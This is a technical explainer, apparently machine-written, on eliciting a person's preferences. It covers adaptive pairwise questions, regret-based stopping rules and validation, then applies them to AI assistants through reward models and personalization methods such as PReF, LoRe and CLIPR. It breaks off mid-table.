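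This doesn't work if the principal is unavailable or the decision can't wait. The person booking the trip may then have to rely on a posterior, and should check whether other plausible priors and scales lead to the same choice. The list of outcomes should also include booking neither trip. The analyst needs to estimate the utility of that outcome too, because the commuter would miss both rides.

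## Choosing the next question and knowing when to stop

Sorting 1,000 outcomes by pairwise comparison takes at least 8,530 questions if the analyst assumes only that the principal's preferences are transitive. This minimum is log₂(1000!), about 8,529.4, rounded up, and is calculated the same way as the 215 comparisons for fifty outcomes. At ten seconds a question, the principal would spend nearly 24 hours answering. Finding only the best outcome takes 999 questions, because every other outcome has to lose at least once.

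Assuming a form for the utility function greatly reduces these numbers. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of three attributes. The possible weights fill a triangle, and each of the 499,500 pairs of outcomes gives at most one straight line across it, separating the weights that favor one outcome from those that favor the other. These lines divide the triangle into at most about 125 billion regions, each with its own ranking. If every answer ruled out half of the remaining regions, 37 answers would be enough to find the right one.

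### Cutting the compatible set

Adaptive questioning uses the answers so far to choose the next question:

1. Find a point near the centre of the compatible set.
2. Look for two realistic outcomes that have about the same utility at that point and whose comparison splits the set nearly evenly.
3. Ask the principal which is better.
4. Add the answer as an inequality, which removes one side of the set.
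5. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

In the earlier hotel example, quiet adds x to a room's utility, a central location adds y, and breakfast adds z, with x + y + z = 1. The first two questions were well chosen.

| Question | Line of equal utility | Answer | Remaining corners (x, y, z) | Share of triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet only, or central only? | x = y | Quiet only | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (½, ½, 0) | 1/2 |
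| Quiet only, or central with breakfast? | x = y + z | Central with breakfast | (0, 0, 1), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) | 1/4 |

The first question's line runs from the corner where only breakfast matters to the midpoint of the opposite side. The second question's line starts at that midpoint and cuts the remaining half into equal parts. If the second question had come first, it would have split the whole triangle into a quarter and three quarters, so a good question at one stage can be a poor one at another.

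The third question in the example, which compared central only with breakfast only, split the remaining region into one sixth and five sixths. The principal happened to give the answer that left the one sixth. Comparing breakfast only with quiet and central would have been safer because it splits the region in half.

With more attributes, the analyst needs a program to find such pairs. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe the best-known procedure, which Toubia, Hauser and Simester published in 2004 for consumer surveys. It finds the analytic centre of the compatible set and surrounds the set with an ellipsoid. The answers so far leave the most doubt along the ellipsoid's longest axis. The two points where this axis leaves the set represent two very different customers. For each customer,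 the program looks for the best product whose utility at the centre stays within a common limit. The two customers would prefer different products from the resulting pair, while someone at the centre would find both about equally good.

### Even splits, information and regret

An even split is a sensible target if the analyst wants to learn the whole function, but another question may be better for a single decision. Suppose the hotel has only two rooms left, one whose only advantage is quiet and one whose only advantage is breakfast. The table compares three possible questions after the first two answers, assuming that the principal makes no mistakes and that every point in the remaining region is equally likely.

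| Next question | Split | Expected information (bits) | Maximum regret after the worse answer | Expected gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast only, or quiet and central? | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| Quiet only, or breakfast only? | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Central only, or breakfast only? | 1/6 and 5/6 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.042 |

Expected information measures how much uncertainty about the function an answer should remove. If the principal never errs and one answer has probability p, it equals

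−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is largest when p is a half. The regret column assumes that the secretary books the room with the lower maximum regret after hearing the answer. Before the question, the best the secretary can do is book the breakfast room, with a maximum regret of 0.5.

The second question is better for this booking because its answer determines which option to book. The first splits the set evenly and gives the most information, so an analyst who expects to use the function for many later decisions could reasonably ask it instead. When the list of available outcomes is long, a natural choice is to ask the person to compare the outcome that has the lowest maximum regret with the alternative that could beat it by the most.

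A question that splits the plausible utility functions evenly can also provide little information when the principal makes mistakes. If half the functions put A far above B and the other half put B far above A, the answer will be reliable and provide almost one bit of information. If all the functions make A and B nearly equal, the answer is still equally likely to go either way, but it is nearly random whichever function is right, so it provides almost no information about which one that is. A Bayesian method can distinguish the two cases because it includes a response error model. According to Wei and colleagues, Bayesian surveys usually choose questions that are expected to minimise the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the region where the weights probably lie.

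### When an answer excludes the truth

Polyhedral cutting discards every function that contradicts an answer. Suppose the principal's true values for quiet, location and breakfast are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, but they mistakenly choose "central only" in the first comparison. This mistake removes the true function from the compatible set, and no later answer can restore it.

The analyst may get no warning that an earlier answer was wrong. Every later question cuts through the inside of the current set of utility functions, so some functions remain whichever answer the principal gives. The inequalities therefore stay consistent and the total slack stays at zero, even though the set is shrinking around a wrong function. If the set keeps shrinking towards the boundary created by an earlier answer, that answer may be wrong, and the analyst should repeat the question.

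The simplest protection against wrong answers is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If each of the principal's answers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of getting all ten cuts right rises with the number of repetitions as follows.

| Times each question is asked | Total answers | Chance that all ten cuts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35% |
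| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |

These figures are optimistic. A person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, even if it was a mistake. Adaptive methods also select close comparisons, where mistakes are most common.

Another approach keeps functions that contradict a limited number of answers. Wei and colleagues describe a version by Bertsimas and O'Hair in which yes-or-no variables can reverse some past answers. A Bayesian method makes such functions less probable without discarding them, so if an early mistake makes a function unlikely, later answers can raise its probability again.

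A truthful answer can rule out the best approximation to a person's utility function if the approximation is too coarse. Wei and colleagues give the example of a person whose utility for an amount x between 0 and 1 is 1 − (x − 1)², which the analyst approximates with straight segments between 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The person compares 0.3 for certain with a lottery that pays 0.1 with probability 0.45 and 0.5 otherwise. They choose the certain amount because its utility is 0.510 and the lottery's is 0.498. The approximation gives the certain amount a utility of only 0.470, below the lottery's 0.498, so adding the person's answer as an inequality rules the approximation out. Wei and colleagues avoid this by using only lotteries whose payoffs are breakpoints, where the approximation is exact.

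### Cuts at right angles

The 2004 method works well in practice, but nobody has proved that its compatible set always shrinks to a single function. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel, so the set gets thinner without getting shorter. Wei and colleagues' June 2026 method prevents this by choosing the cuts first and then working out which pairs of products produce them.

Each round starts with the smallest ball that contains the compatible set. With N weights that add up to 1, the method makes N − 1 cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another. If every answer is correct, the ball's radius after the round is at most

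√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

times what it was before. With three weights, four questions are enough to halve it. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of unknowns grows. With 15 weights, and so 14 free ones, a round takes 14 questions and is certain to reduce the radius by only 3.6 per cent. Halving it could take 266 questions.

The guarantee is also little help in judging how efficient the first few questions are. In a worked example, the true weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the method starts from the whole triangle of possible weights. The smallest ball containing it is centred at (0.5, 0.5, 0), on the triangle's edge. Half the area remains after two cuts and about a fifth after four, whereas four cuts that each halved the area would leave a sixteenth. Over the four cuts, the greatest distance between two compatible functions, measured in the first two weights, falls from 1.41 to 0.45. Four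 halving cuts, each across the longest side, would reduce it to 0.35.

Wei and colleagues compared the new method with the older one by starting both from a long, narrow compatible set. The older method's first four cuts were nearly parallel and left the range of one unknown unchanged, though they reduced the range of another faster than the new method did. After 12 questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

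A larger test used 100 simulated customers who compared wireless headsets by price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. Each customer answered 30 questions without error, and the program did not know in advance which attributes each customer liked or disliked. With the new method, the central estimate had the right sign for all four attributes after two questions, and every function in the compatible set did after about ten. The theoretical bound was 39 questions. The new method generally had lower utility errors than the older one. The researchers also used the compatible sets to find the highest price at which each customer would still choose a new headset over a competitor's, and the new method's prices were generally closer to the true limit.

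However, the simulated customers were very similar. Their weights for price, battery life and comfort varied around −0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the test shows how the methods perform for one kind of customer. The program also had to discover that customers prefer a lower price, which most analysts would already know.

The method can produce comparisons that people would struggle to make. In its version for sums of money, one question offers a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a 75.1 per cent chance of 0.5, and the second gives a 24.6 per cent chance of 1.5 and a 0.3 per cent chance of 2.5. Both otherwise pay nothing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries with many outcomes may lead to more mistakes. The method has no protection against these mistakes, and no human participants tested it.

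### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A utility function can predict a person's answers without having the right weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study both predicting answers and recovering the weights, when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They distinguish between questions drawn at random from a fixed source and questions the analyst chooses.

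| Goal | Answers | Questions given | Questions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict comparisons | No errors | Efficient | Efficient |
| Predict comparisons | Errors | Not always; efficient under conditions on the questions and errors | Efficient under conditions on the errors |
| Recover weights | No errors | Sometimes impossible | Efficient |
| Recover weights | Errors | Efficient with Bradley–Terry errors and varied questions | Efficient with Bradley–Terry errors |

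"Efficient" means that the number of answers needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of attributes and the required accuracy. When the questions are given rather than chosen and the answers contain no errors, the number of answers needed for prediction is roughly proportional to the number of attributes divided by the permitted share of wrong predictions.

The proof that recovery can fail uses questions in which one outcome is better on every attribute. Any non-negative weights then predict every error-free answer correctly, so even an unlimited number of answers would reveal nothing about the true weights. Suppose a secretary learned only from bookings where one hotel was cheaper, quieter and more central than the other. The secretary could predict every such booking but still not know how to choose between a cheap hotel and a quiet one.

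The difficulty of predicting noisy answers matters less in practice. The proof that they are hard to predict assumes that the source supplies only a pair of outcomes so close in utility that the principal's answer is almost a coin toss. Learning which outcome is better then takes a huge number of answers, but choosing the wrong one loses the principal very little utility.

An analyst who can choose the questions can recover the weights by halving the set of possible weights along one direction at a time. With m weights and a permitted error of ε, the number of questions grows as m log(√m/ε). For three weights, eight questions are enough to get within 0.1 of the true weights, and 14 to get within 0.01, if each halving is exact and no answer is wrong.

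When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat every question and follow a clear majority. If the vote is close, they stop cutting in that direction, because the true weights probably lie near the line. Their guarantee needs far more repetitions than a person would tolerate. For three weights, an error of 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and a Bradley–Terry principal whose noise level σ is 0.1 on the utility scale, the formula in the proof gives about 700 repetitions of each of the eight questions. Such a principal picks the better of two outcomes 0.1 apart in utility about 73 per cent of the time.

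Ge and colleagues also claim that under Bradley–Terry errors their method needs far fewer answers than learning from given questions, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The number of repetitions in it grows as 1/ε², the same rate as the number of answers needed with given but varied questions. Their results most clearly support choosing questions when the given ones would leave some weights undetermined.

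### Fixing the questions in advance

Adaptive questioning isn't always possible, because the principal may be available only once or may prefer to rank a set of outcomes on paper. The analyst then has to choose a reference set that will be informative whatever the answers are.

Beuthe and Scannella faced this problem in a study of Belgian roads, where they wanted a function that could rank all 353 proposed projects. They argue that the reference set therefore shouldn't consist only of the best projects, and that the analyst should describe any invented projects as concretely as real ones. Their fractional factorial plan varies the attributes independently, so safety, for example, doesn't always improve with the benefit-cost ratio.

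A plan for the hotel example could have the person rank four of the eight kinds of room, the one with no advantages and the three with exactly two. This plan is balanced, because each attribute is present in two of the four rooms and each combination of levels of any two attributes occurs once. The room with no advantages must come last, and the order of the other three reveals the order of x, y and z, which leaves a sixth of the triangle. But the ranking doesn't show whether quiet is worth more than location and breakfast together, so even a balanced plan can omit the comparison that matters for a decision. Three adaptive questions that each split the remaining area evenly would leave an eighth.

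A fixed list of questions helps when the principal makes mistakes, because an early error can't change which questions come later. The list may also include comparisons whose answers conflict with the error and so reveal it.

Beuthe and Scannella fitted several variants of UTA to the reference projects and tested them on others, for both the linear function mentioned earlier and a concave one. The variant that maximises the smallest differences in utility appeared to give more precise results for both. In a later comparison on two data sets, Beuthe and Scannella (2001) again found that the rules for choosing among compatible functions differ in how well they predict. They also simulated principals for whom the attributes interact, and report that UTA handled this effectively by adjusting its coefficients. An adjusted function may predict well enough to rank road projects, but its marginal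 functions would no longer describe what each attribute contributes separately.

### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop is that one available outcome is necessarily at least as good as all the others, even if the compatible set is still large. In the hotel example, if the only rooms available were quiet only and central only, the first answer would settle the booking with half the triangle still compatible. Wei and colleagues instead stop when the set is small enough. This suits an analyst who wants to know the weights themselves, but it may waste the time of a principal who just wants a room.

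If no outcome is necessarily best, the analyst can stop once the maximum regret is acceptably small. The procedure by Argyris and colleagues calculates how much better one outcome could be than another, which shows how much value the principal might lose by ending the questions early. It also identifies outcomes that no compatible function ranks first. The principal should set the limit in terms they understand. For example, if breakfast contributes 0.20, a regret of 0.05 is a quarter of the value of breakfast.

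A third rule is to stop when further answers wouldn't change the choice, or would improve it too little to justify the trouble of answering. In the example with two rooms left, asking directly about them has an expected gain of 0.056. Once the principal has answered, further questions have no value for that booking, even if they would split the set evenly. The calculation should cover more than one question ahead if possible, because two answers together may change a choice that neither would change alone.

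### Checking the result

All three stopping rules assume that the answers and the chosen form of the function are correct, so the analyst also needs to check the function against data that weren't used to fit it. The usual test is to hold back some comparisons and see how many the function predicts. The result is fairer if these pairs resemble the choices the function will be used to make. The analyst shouldn't choose them by the adaptive rule, which favours close comparisons that are hard for any function to predict, or use pairs in which one outcome dominates, which are too easy.

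A short test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the function predicts eight of ten held-out answers, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Someone guessing at random would get at least eight right about one time in eighteen.

By repeating some questions, the analyst can learn what accuracy to expect. If 8 to 15 per cent of single answers are wrong, as estimated earlier, even the true utility function would match only 85 to 92 per cent of the held-out answers. The analyst should wait some time before repeating a question and reverse the order of the two outcomes, so that the principal is less likely to answer from memory or favour whichever comes first.

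The analyst can use Kendall's τ to compare a predicted ranking with a held-out one. Five outcomes form ten pairs, so a prediction that reverses two pairs has a τ of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. The measure weights all pairs equally, so swapping the two best outcomes lowers τ as much as swapping the two worst, though only the first mistake would change which outcome the analyst recommends.

The ranking used for this test must also be new. Beuthe and Scannella point out that several functions can have the same τ on the reference projects and still rank other projects differently. If the analyst picks a function because of its τ on one set of outcomes, only its τ on another set shows how well it predicts.

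## Learning one user's preferences in an AI assistant

An AI assistant that books rooms or drafts letters is in much the same position as the secretary in the hotel example. The user is the principal, and the outcomes are the assistant's possible actions or replies. But hotel listings and draft replies are text, so the assistant has to identify and score their attributes before it can fit a utility function.

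Users also express their preferences to an assistant in several forms. Choosing between two replies is a pairwise comparison. When a user edits a draft, we can infer that they prefer the new version to the old one, although a single edit may change length, tone and content together. A user who sends a draft unchanged may only have found it good enough. An answer in words can cover many outcomes at once, but someone has to translate it into constraints.

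### A booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference. A language model reads the listings and proposes three attributes: price, quiet and closeness to the venue. After the user confirms the list, the model scores every hotel from 0 to 1 on each attribute. For price, €200 a night scores 0 and €80 scores 1. The assistant assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights p, q and c that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

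Two earlier bookings provide comparisons. The user once paid more for a quieter room and once accepted a longer walk to save money. If the gain and the loss in score were the same size each time, these choices imply q ≥ p and p ≥ c. (The example leaves out the margin and assumes that the user makes no mistakes.) The compatible weights (p, q, c) form a triangle with corners at (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Three hotels have rooms:

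| Hotel | Price | Quiet | Closeness | Utility at (0, 1, 0) | Utility at (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Utility at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As before, the largest and smallest differences between two hotels occur at the corners. With more attributes, the assistant would find these differences with a linear program. Hotel A beats C at every corner, so the preference is necessary and the assistant can discard C. But B could be better than A by up to 0.5 or worse by up to 0.25.

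The assistant therefore shows the user both hotels and asks which is better. The user picks A, and the assistant books it. The answer also adds the constraint 0.5p − 0.5q + 0.75c ≥ 0, which replaces the corner (0, 1, 0) with (2/9, 5/9, 2/9). The largest possible weight on quiet falls from 1 to 5/9.

The user's next trip has two hotel options. D scores 0.75 on price, 0.5 on quiet and 0.75 on closeness, while E scores 0.25, 0.75 and 0.25. D is now better by 0.08 to 0.25 under all compatible weights, so the assistant can book it without asking. Before the user chose between A and B, E could have been better by as much as 0.25.

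With a dozen attributes and only a few answers, few preferences would be necessary, meaning that they hold under every utility function consistent with the answers. An assistant that asked the user every time a preference wasn't necessary would be tiresome. It could act when the maximum regret is small if the booking is refundable, and require a necessary preference for bookings it can't undo.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) tested how well a weighted sum predicts real people's answers. Each user answered comparisons until the elicitation algorithm stopped, then answered ten more that the researchers chose at random. The user's fitted function predicted 75.8 per cent of the extra answers on average. This may understate its accuracy, because users could also answer "too close to call", and the test counted that answer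 as correctly predicted only if the two options' fitted utilities were exactly equal.

### Reward models

Developers of language models usually fit a single utility function for everyone. This function, called a reward model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and scores how good the reply is. Developers train it on people's comparisons of replies by minimising the logistic loss, as in the Bradley–Terry model described earlier. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

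| | Fit for one user | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the comparisons | One person | Many people, pooled |
| Number of comparisons | A few dozen | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Form of the function | A sum over attributes | A neural network |
| Result | A function for each user | One function for all users |

A neural network can represent interactions between attributes, which a sum can't, and it can score replies that nobody has listed or described by attributes. It needs so many comparisons mainly because of this flexibility.

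Pooling causes a different problem, because the model treats disagreement between people as error. Suppose 70 per cent of users always prefer a short reply and 30 per cent always prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the short reply a utility advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would give the same advantage if every user preferred short replies but chose the long one by mistake 30 per cent of the time. An assistant that follows this model gives short replies to everyone, including the people who never want them, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

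### Shared base rewards and individual weights

Training a separate neural network for each user would avoid pooling, but it takes far too many answers. In simulations by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to perform fully. Their own method, PReF, returns to a weighted sum:

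r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the user's reward. The base rewards φ are the outputs of a neural network that all users share, and only the weights w belong to the individual. The form is additive, but its parts differ from marginal functions. A marginal function depends on one attribute that the analyst has chosen, whereas a base reward depends on the whole text and may have no obvious meaning.

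PReF learns the base rewards from many users' comparisons while estimating those users' weights. The result isn't unique, because we can mix the base rewards together and change the weights to compensate without altering any user's reward, so a weight means little by itself. To interpret what the network had learned, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the replies at either end of each main direction of variation and asked it to label that direction. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", matched traits the researchers had used to create the data.

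For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and PReF estimates only the weights, by logistic regression with a penalty on large values. The penalty has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. PReF then asks about the pair whose predicted difference in reward could be furthest from the truth. It measures this doubt by

√(dᵀH⁻¹d)

where d lists the differences between the two replies on each base reward, and the matrix H adds up the information from earlier answers and the penalty.

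Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for formality. The user has compared four pairs of replies that differ by one unit in brevity, choosing the briefer reply twice and the less brief one twice. With a penalty of 0.1, the doubt is 0.95 for another such pair and 3.16 for a pair that differs by one unit in formality, so the next question should be about formality. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

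Most of the evidence for PReF comes from simulated users. In one data set, a language model played 84 users with two style traits each, such as concise and formal. After a new user had given five answers, replies fitted to that user won 77 per cent of comparisons with the original replies. This rose to 83 per cent after ten answers and 85 per cent after twenty.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a live test with 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Their breakdown of the results covers only 25 of the volunteers. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a standard reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a personalised version. The personalised version won 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent. Some volunteers almost always preferred it, while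 others were close to indifferent.

That result probably reflects revision as well as personalisation. The researchers produced the personalised reply by having GPT-4o revise its standard reply in many styles, then picking the revision that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Comparing it with revisions chosen for a different volunteer would show how much the individual weights contributed.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. It tests how often this model predicts which of two replies a new user prefers. The "shared model" in the table is a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons.

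| Data | New users | Answers from each | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 real annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The first row is the least informative about people because its simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of scores from ten existing reward models, which guaranteed that LoRe's assumption held. The other two rows use real people's recorded judgements, but nobody in the study received a reply that LoRe had personalised.

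The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for about four answers per person. LoRe's accuracy rose as it received more answers, so the individual weights help. But some of the gain may come from the base rewards, which could predict better than the shared model even if every user had the same weights. The comparison didn't include a model that would test this.

A live experiment gives more reason for doubt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated replies for PRISM. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which:

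- a standard model with no data from PRISM;
- a standard model with a description of the user in its prompt;
- a model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences together;
- a model fine-tuned with a separate set of learned weights for each user.

The weights in the last model combine shared components, as in PReF and LoRe, but they steer the language model directly instead of feeding a separate reward function. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, though the personalised one was only marginally better than the one trained on pooled preferences. The participants' tastes may have changed in two years, so an assistant that asked fresh questions might gain more from personalisation.

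*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes PReF and LoRe for estimating a new user's weights without drawing on what similar users preferred, and for acting on a single estimate with no measure of its uncertainty. The second criticism matters more for an assistant that has to decide whether to ask the user a question. PReF uses uncertainty to choose its questions, but it then selects a reply as if the estimated weights were correct.

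### Where linear programming is still used

Decision analysts still use linear programs of the UTA type, and *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* builds on one. In machine learning, statistical fitting has largely replaced them. PReF and LoRe both use the logistic loss, as standard reward models do. This loss works well with the gradient methods that train neural networks, and it can be fitted to thousands of answers from different people even when some contradict each other.

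An exception is the method in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compares trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, with later steps counting for less, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, the constraint allows the rejected one's total reward to exceed the chosen one's by at most a tolerance ε. The same ε applies to every answer, and the method keeps the whole set of rewards that satisfy the constraints.

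Setting every reward to zero satisfies all the constraints when ε is 0 or more, for the same reason as in the early UTA examples. To avoid this useless solution, Kim and colleagues suggest either choosing the reward function in the set that scores an expert's behaviour furthest above random behaviour, or asking people how strong their preferences are so that the constraints can include a margin.

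They also claim that a function from the set will rarely be wrong about new comparisons. With thirty answers and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives an upper bound of 22 per cent on how often it misses a new comparison by ε or more. The bound can't hold for every function in the set, because the formula doesn't account for the number of unknowns. If each of 1,000 outcomes has its own utility, some function will reproduce the thirty answers and reverse most of the other pairs.

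One experiment compared the linear program with a statistical method in a simulated problem with ten states and two actions. The linear program's error fell faster as the number of answers grew. But the simulated person always chose the better trajectory, while the statistical method assumed that choices contained Bradley–Terry errors. The result therefore shows that assuming the wrong response error model can slow learning, but not that linear programming handles real people's mistakes better.

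The two approaches can also be combined. Once the base rewards are fixed, LoRe's weights lie in the same kind of polyhedron as those in the booking example. A linear program could then check whether one reply is better than another under every set of weights that fits the user's answers, or fits them within a limit on total slack. Neither PReF nor LoRe runs this check before choosing a reply.

### Asking in words

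The booking assistant asked the user to compare two hotels, but a language model can also ask what the user wants. In GATE, a system from 2023, a language model asks open-ended questions and then predicts the user's choices from the transcript, without fitting a utility function.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combine a language model with explicit weights. Their system, OPEN, is the closest of these to the booking assistant. In their test, it learned which news articles a person would like to read:

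1. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. The program gives each feature's weight a normal prior, with a wider spread for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers questions that compare two options with two features each. There are 45 such options and 990 pairs, and it picks the pair with the highest expected information.
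4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question and writes example articles to go with it.
5. The program updates its beliefs about the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's weights predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers, which supports keeping an explicit utility function. OPEN's pairwise questions also worked better than those GPT-4 chose by itself, but open-ended questions far outperformed both. This makes sense because a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, whereas a sentence such as "I follow science but never read about celebrities" describes two weights.

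Sentences can be harder to turn into constraints, however. If a user says that quiet matters more than price, the assistant can't safely infer that q ≥ p, because the user may be thinking of a €20 difference in price when the assistant's scale covers €120. "I'd pay €30 more to go from the noisiest room to the quietest" is more useful. In the booking example, €30 is a quarter of the price range, so this means q ≥ 0.25p.

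The best kind of question may also change during a conversation. *When and How to Ask* (2026) showed people eight dialogue scenarios and let them choose which kind of question the system should ask. Early in a conversation, they mostly chose questions about attributes over questions about particular items, but no single kind suited every scenario. These choices show which questions people like to be asked, and those may not be the most informative ones for the system.

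Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) represent preferences as written rules instead of weights in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. Their system, CLIPR, starts with example requests and possible actions, but isn't told which actions the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the actions where the conversation hasn't yet established the user's preference. It asks the user about them until it judges that it has enough information, then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

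CLIPR later receives feedback on each decision. If its accuracy falls well below its usual level, it may ask the user to clarify and then propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has already judged. This test resembles the requirement that a utility function reproduce a person's earlier answers, but CLIPR can accept rules that get some of those decisions wrong.

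The next table gives the percentage of decisions by CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER that matched the user's preferences. CIPHER learns from the user's corrections to its output. For its simulated tests, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Test | User | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | Simulated | 83.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 |
| Tidying a house | Simulated | 47.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 |
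| Fetching objects | Simulated | 67.1 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Kitchen study, familiar requests | 30 real people | 84.0 | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| Kitchen study, new kinds of request | 30 real people | 87.3 | 85.3 | 80.5 |

CLIPR had the highest average in every test, but its small lead over GATE on new kinds of request was not statistically significant. The simulated tests also suit a method that writes rules. For example, the researchers used fixed priorities, such as Coke before Pepsi before Sprite, to decide which object the simulated user wanted, and rules can express such an order completely. Rules are less suited to trade-offs. Given only "prefer quiet rooms" and "prefer cheap rooms", the language model has to decide each time whether a quiet room is worth €30 more.

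The study with real people used one fixed preference profile for all three methods, so its accuracy figures measure how well each method recovered that profile. However, 96.7 per cent of participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences.

Replacing the simulated user with people also changed the order of the methods. On the familiar kitchen requests, GATE scored 100 per cent and CLIPR 94.6 with a simulated user, but GATE scored 69.5 and CLIPR 84.0 with real participants. Some of the change may be because GATE could ask 15 questions in the simulation and only five with real participants, but people probably also give vaguer answers than a language model reading from a profile.

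Kirk and colleagues studied this difference by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in the same experiment. The simulated users put the four models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individuals' judgements much less accurately than those people's own consistency would allow. They also discussed different topics from the real participants and were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Simulation can therefore help compare methods on average, but it is weak evidence that a method has learned what a particular person wants.

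### Misread and correlated attributes

When the assistant books a hotel because the preference is necessary, it relies on the scores being right. Suppose the language model gave hotel D a score of 0.5 for quiet because the listing mentions soundproofed rooms on a lively street. D is better than E under all compatible weights only if its true quiet score is above 0.35. If the true score is 0.25, E could be better by up to 0.06, and the linear program would not reveal the error.

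The assistant can guard against this by giving each uncertain score a range and comparing D's lowest score with E's highest. If D is no longer necessarily preferred to E, the assistant should look for better evidence about the hotel, such as guest reviews, before asking the user, because the user knows how much they value quiet but probably doesn't know how noisy the street is.

Misreading a score in a past choice does more lasting harm, because the resulting constraint affects every later decision. The user may have paid more for a room because it had air conditioning, while the assistant recorded only that it was quieter. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants could correct such inferences. After each of 20 choices, the system showed them the three attributes that seemed to matter most and stated its inferences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". Participants could affirm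 or remove each statement. Their responses could reveal a wrong guess about the reason for a choice, but a user who does value quiet would affirm the statement even if the listing had misled the model about the noise.

When attributes are correlated, comparisons may not show which one the user values, even if all the scores are right. Suppose that in every comparison so far, the longer reply also cited more sources, and the user always chose it. These choices imply only that length and sources together have a positive value. A utility function that puts all the weight on sources fits them, but so does one that puts it all on length, which would favour padding. Both would pass a test on held-out comparisons in which the longer reply still cites more sources.

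An assistant that writes its own replies can separate a user's preferences for length and for sources more easily than a secretary can separate preferences about hotels, because it can show the user a short reply with sources next to a long one without any. Adaptive methods such as PReF look for such pairs, but only among differences that their learned base rewards capture. If length and sources always went together in the training data, a single base reward may cover both, and then no choice of weights can separate them.

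### Options beyond the range the user has judged

An assistant may search thousands of hotels or generate hundreds of replies, then choose the one with the highest fitted utility. This search tends to find options unlike any the user has judged.

Suppose a user's true utility for a reply of L hundred words is L(6 − L)/9, which rises to 1 at 300 words and falls to 0 at 600. The user has compared only replies of 50 to 200 words and has always chosen the longer one. A straight line with a positive slope fits all these answers and would also correctly predict every new comparison in that range.

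| Length in words | Judged by the user | True utility | Rank under the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Yes | 0.31 | 4 |
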